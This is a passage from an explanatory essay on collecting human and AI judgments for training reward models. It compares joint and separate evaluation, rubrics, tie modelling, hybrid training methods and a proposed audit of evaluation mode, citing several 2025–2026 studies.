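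The simplest way to supply a missing reference point is to put it in the instructions. Developers can show a worked example of each score, give the usual range of an attribute, or write a rubric (a list of criteria an answer should meet). In the CD-changer study, a sentence about the market range removed the reversal.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested fuller instructions with professional translators, who marked errors in one translation at a time and scored it from 0 to 100. The new version added a tutorial, steps of 5 points and a description of each band of scores. For example, a score of 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision. The average disagreement between two translators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, while the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds. Translators disagreed with their own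 earlier scores about as much as before (5.5 points, compared with 5.9). The instructions probably led translators to use the scale more similarly without making each one much more consistent.

General descriptions of scores don't help much with completeness, because the standard changes with every prompt. Labelers need a reference list of what a full answer to each prompt would contain, written by someone who knows the subject. Partial information may fix some reversals and leave others. In the invented two-attribute model, k is the share of the hard attribute that separate evaluation picks up. A reference list that raised k from 0.2 to 0.6 would put the thorough answer A ahead of B, by 5.28 to 5.04, but the warm, thin answer C would still lead with 5.88.

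A language model can write a rubric for each case. The reward model in *Think Before You Score* writes a checklist of typically 8 to 14 points for each generated picture, marks each point 0 or 1, and then gives the picture a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions call for only two or three points on aesthetics and state that following the prompt should count most "by construction". They also require a 0 on any point where the model is uncertain.

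These rules are choices about values. A rubric makes the weights depend less on whether the judge sees one picture or two, and more on what the rubric's author thought important. A judge who follows the rubric closely will miss whatever its author left out, although these instructions let serious problems outside the checklist affect the score.

### Several answers, each with its own score

When raters see several answers together and score each one, the other answers serve as a reference point, so nobody has to write one. Raters can also show that all the answers are poor, which they can't do by only choosing among them.

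Zouhar and colleagues tested this in a larger study of English–Japanese translation. Each document had ten translations, one of them by a professional human translator. They varied the number of translations on the screen and kept the scale and instructions the same. Disagreement is measured in points out of 100.

| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Disagreement between translators | Disagreement with own earlier score | Errors marked per passage |
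|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

When translators saw three translations on the screen instead of one, they took 31% less time and agreed more with one another, though each translator's own ratings were no more consistent. They also marked fewer errors and gave each of the ten translations a higher average score. Some of the extra agreement could therefore come from quicker, more lenient reading.

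The human translation ranked fifth when translators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at once. It went from 1.0 point behind one of the AI systems to 3.2 points ahead. The number of translations shown at once is a plausible cause because the scale didn't change, but Zouhar and colleagues did not test whether the change in rank was larger than chance would produce. The study may also understate the effect, because even the translators who saw one translation at a time eventually scored every version of a document and could go back to earlier screens.

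In the study of news translation by Song and colleagues, marking errors side by side also raised agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Translators even became more consistent at marking the same error in translations they had not seen side by side. They may have carried a standard over from one comparison to the next, but their extra year of experience by then may also have helped.

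Judges who score answers together can still notice irrelevant differences, and each score also depends partly on the other answers shown. Zouhar and colleagues found that showing a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. Grouping answers at random evens out this effect across systems, but it remains as noise when a reward model is trained on individual scores.

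### Attributes before the overall verdict

Asking about accuracy, completeness and tone separately makes it harder for one noticeable quality to determine the whole judgment. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Annotators wrote a reason for each verdict, which took about 12 minutes per pair, or about $5 at $25 an hour.

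In 10.2% of pairs, annotators preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another. The relative weight of these criteria can decide the winner only in such pairs, because the criteria don't conflict in the rest. Evaluation mode may still matter in the other pairs, because each criterion is broad. For example, judging relevance alone can require weighing completeness against concision.

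Asking about each attribute separately doesn't give judges the reference point they lack, so completeness ratings will still bunch together, but a developer who has those ratings separately can rescale them afterwards. In the two-attribute model, A and C have true completeness scores of 8 and 3, but a judge who sees each one alone would rate them 5.6 and 4.6. Multiplying the gap by five restores it but also multiplies the noise by five. Rescaling can't help if the judge can't perceive the attribute at all.

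Someone must also decide how to combine the attributes. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) has an AI judge weight them by comparing their importance. If completeness and tone are the only attributes, and the judge rates completeness three times as important, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. On 620 difficult pairs, a version that allows for the judge's uncertainty raised the weakest judge's accuracy from 69.8% to 75.4%, and combining the result with a direct score raised it to 77.6%. The strongest judge did best with a direct score alone, at 87.4%.

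The benefit seems to depend on the judge and the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve AI judges and found that asking about each criterion in a separate request made little difference on average. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate requests made every judge agree less with people. Neither study shows whether answering the attribute questions first changes a person's overall verdict.

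### Ties and strength of preference

Allowing a tie removes the pressure to separate equally good answers by some trivial difference. Developers don't have to discard the ties, as a plain Bradley–Terry loss requires, because Davidson's extension of the formula gives them a probability:

P(tie) = ν·exp((r(A) + r(B))/2) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + ν·exp((r(A) + r(B))/2)]

The constant ν measures how readily judges call a tie. If ν is 2 and two answers have equal scores, judges call a tie half the time and pick each answer a quarter of the time.

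Groups of annotators differ greatly in how readily they declare ties. In the data from Mikhailov and colleagues, ties made up 2.5% of the verdicts on naturalness in Hindi and 95.1% in French. The answers also differed between the two languages, but probably not enough to explain this gap. A model with a single tie parameter ν for all groups would treat annotators' caution as evidence that the answers are equally good.

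Annotators may also record a tie because they couldn't check for a difference. They called 72.4% of pairs equally truthful, and some of those pairs may contain an error that nobody found. A separate "can't tell" option would distinguish unchecked differences from real ties with almost no extra effort.

If judges rate how much better one answer is, their ratings show whether a unanimous vote reflects a large difference or only a trivial flaw. Song and colleagues gave judges five options, ranging from one translation being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. They estimate that this costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. Neither ties nor strength ratings help if comparing the answers has made an irrelevant quality seem important, because the judge will then report a strong preference for the answer that has it.

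### Training on both kinds of signal

Comparisons are better at ordering similar answers, and ratings show where the order sits on a scale. Zhao and colleagues combined the two for their Chinese paintings. They first calculated each painting's strength, q, from the comparisons, then converted it to a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4·σ(a·q + b)

They chose a and b to fit the paintings whose ratings the experts most agreed on, and pulled those paintings towards their ratings while calculating q. Two ways of calculating q then gave the same order for 98.5% of pairs. The method needs a lot of data, since it used 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings. It also settles most conflicts in favour of joint evaluation, because the comparisons determine the order of every painting outside the small set the experts most agreed on.

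Other methods use comparisons to train a model that scores one answer at a time. In *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes criteria for the prompt, adds them to a fixed set, and scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, several times each. Training rewards each score for the chosen answer that is above the rejected answer's average, and each score for the rejected answer that is below the chosen answer's average, so nobody has to supply a rating. The table compares the resulting model's accuracy at picking the better answer with that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data.

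| Test | Before training | Bradley–Terry | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.1% | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| RM-Bench, which varies the answers' style | 71.0% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| RM-Bench, hardest pairs | 62.8% | 56.2% | 74.7% |

Bradley–Terry training made the model worse on the hardest pairs, which suggests that the model learned some superficial patterns from the comparisons. Scoring against written criteria seems to have limited this. But PaTaRM, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, also reasons in words before giving a score, so the criteria may not account for all of the difference.

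The advantage carried over to best-of-8 selection when the answers came from a small model. The selected answers beat those of a reference model 20.0% of the time with PaTaRM, 14.7% with Bradley–Terry and 14.2% with a random pick. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the win rate was 59.9% with either reward model. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the comparisons still limits the result. If labelers chose assertive answers, the reward model has to find criteria that justify those choices.

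The image reward model in *Think Before You Score* starts from ratings. It learned from about 48,000 separately scored images, and then from about 4,000 pairs. The researchers found that a Bradley–Terry reward pushed scores towards the two ends of the scale, because widening a gap always paid, even when the order was already right. They replaced it with a reward that stops at a margin, m. A score s for the preferred image earns the reward if:

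s − (average score of the other image) > m

Training doesn't reward any further lead, so it doesn't push the model to turn a slight preference into a large one. On one image generation test, training on pairs raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% with ties left out, or from 62.8% to 63.9% with each tie counted as half right. On an image editing test, it raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%. The editing pairs were made from images already collected for separate scoring, so that gain may come more from the ranking objective than from side-by-side judgment. AI judges often give coarse scores, but over the whole of training, the share of tied scores on the generation test fell from 56.6% to 20.7%.

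Comparisons can also focus on one quality. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) started with answers already marked as passing or failing a criterion, such as factual correctness. One model wrote a version of each answer that should get the opposite mark, changing as little else as possible, and a second model checked the pair in both orders. They trained a small judge on the single answers, the pairs or both, then had it mark new answers one at a time. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, the judge scored 74.5 before training, 75.9 after training on pairs alone, 87.9 after training on single answers alone and 90.4 after training on both.

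Pairs alone were of little use because they don't show where the pass mark lies. When added to single labels, they showed which difference decided the mark. The pairs hold everything else nearly constant, so the judge has little chance to learn an irrelevant preference from them, but it also learns nothing from them about qualities the developer didn't choose.

### Disagreement as a flag for review

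A developer can collect both joint and separate judgments on a sample and send the contradictions to a reviewer. Doing this for all the data would be expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts, on 650 questions with six answers each, would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. A sample of 500 pairs like those in Bansal and colleagues' study would produce about 70 cases in which annotators rated one response higher but chose the other.

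A reviewer who is asked only to pick the right verdict will favour the joint verdict, because the reviewer also sees both answers. It would be better to ask which quality changed the result, and whether that quality should count for a user who reads only one answer.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, instead train an AI judge to be consistent by rewarding it when its separate scores and its choices agree. Consistency rose from 60.6% in the original model to 65.5% after the full training. Leaving out the stage that rewards consistency lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 74.5%, so the stage appears to help accuracy a little. But both flagging disagreements and training for agreement miss any error that appears in both formats, such as always favoring the longer answer.

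### An audit of mode and scale

A developer can test whether evaluation mode changes the values in its own data with a fairly small experiment. It would write four answers to each of about 40 typical prompts: thorough and warm, thorough and dry, thin and warm, and thin and dry. Thoroughness is hard to judge alone, while warmth is easy. The edit-and-check method of Zangooei and colleagues is a good way to produce these answers, with a person confirming that the extra points are true and useful. Adding a thin answer padded to the length of the thorough one would show whether judges respond to content or length.

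The developer then randomly assigns each judge to one of four tasks, all with the same criteria.

| | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint evaluation** | Which of these two answers is better, or are they equal? | Rate each of these two answers from 1 to 7 |
| **Separate evaluation** | Is this answer good enough to send? | Rate this answer from 1 to 7 |

When people judge answers separately, no one should see two answers to the same prompt. They will still form a standard from the answers they see to other prompts, so the developer should also analyse each person's first judgment on its own.

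The main test sets the thorough, dry answer against the thin, warm one. For ratings, the calculation is:

lead = average rating of the thorough, dry answer − average rating of the thin, warm answer

mode effect = lead in joint evaluation − lead in separate evaluation

For choices, the lead is the difference between the shares of judges who pick each answer, or between the shares who would send each one. If judges would send nearly every answer, the prompts are too easy for the second measure to distinguish between answers.

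| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The thorough answer does better in joint evaluation on both scales | Mode effect |
| It leads reliably in joint evaluation and trails reliably in separate evaluation | Joint–separate reversal |
| Joint and separate results match, but choices and ratings differ | Scale effect |
| Two dry answers, one thorough and one thin, get equal ratings alone but not together | Missing reference point |
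| Two thin answers, one warm and one dry, get equal ratings alone but not together | Comparison exaggerates tone |
| Results differ no more than they do between two groups doing the same task | Noise |

To measure noise, a second group should repeat both the joint and the separate ratings on the same answers. Suppose two groups favor opposite answers in 32% of pairs when rating separately and in 18% when rating jointly. If errors are independent and equally likely in every pair, each group errs in 20% of pairs when rating separately and 10% when rating jointly. Noise alone would then make joint and separate ratings disagree in 26% of pairs (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). If they disagree in 34%, the formula applied earlier to the 2023 data implies that the preference truly reverses in about 17% of pairs.

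Some judges should also see a few of their own items again days later, to distinguish each judge's own inconsistency from lasting differences between people. For an AI judge, repeated requests can serve the same purpose. A firm choice between answers with almost equal average scores is not a reversal. Yagubyan calls it the pairwise–pointwise gap.

Detecting a mode effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 350 ratings of each of the two main answers in each mode, if the judgments are independent. If the study also collects the same number of choices, at $5 for a pair and $2.50 for a single answer, the main test would cost about $7,000 before any repeats. Including the pairs that differ in only one attribute would cost more.

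To make the results more useful, the developer could give half of the people rating single answers a list of the points that a full answer should cover. If their ratings move towards the joint result, the divergence came from a missing reference point, and giving raters the list also fixes it. The developer could also put a plausible false claim into some of the answers. If the claim doesn't lower an answer's ratings or make judges choose it less often, the judges can't detect that kind of error in any of the four formats, and the developer needs fact-checking or expert judges instead.
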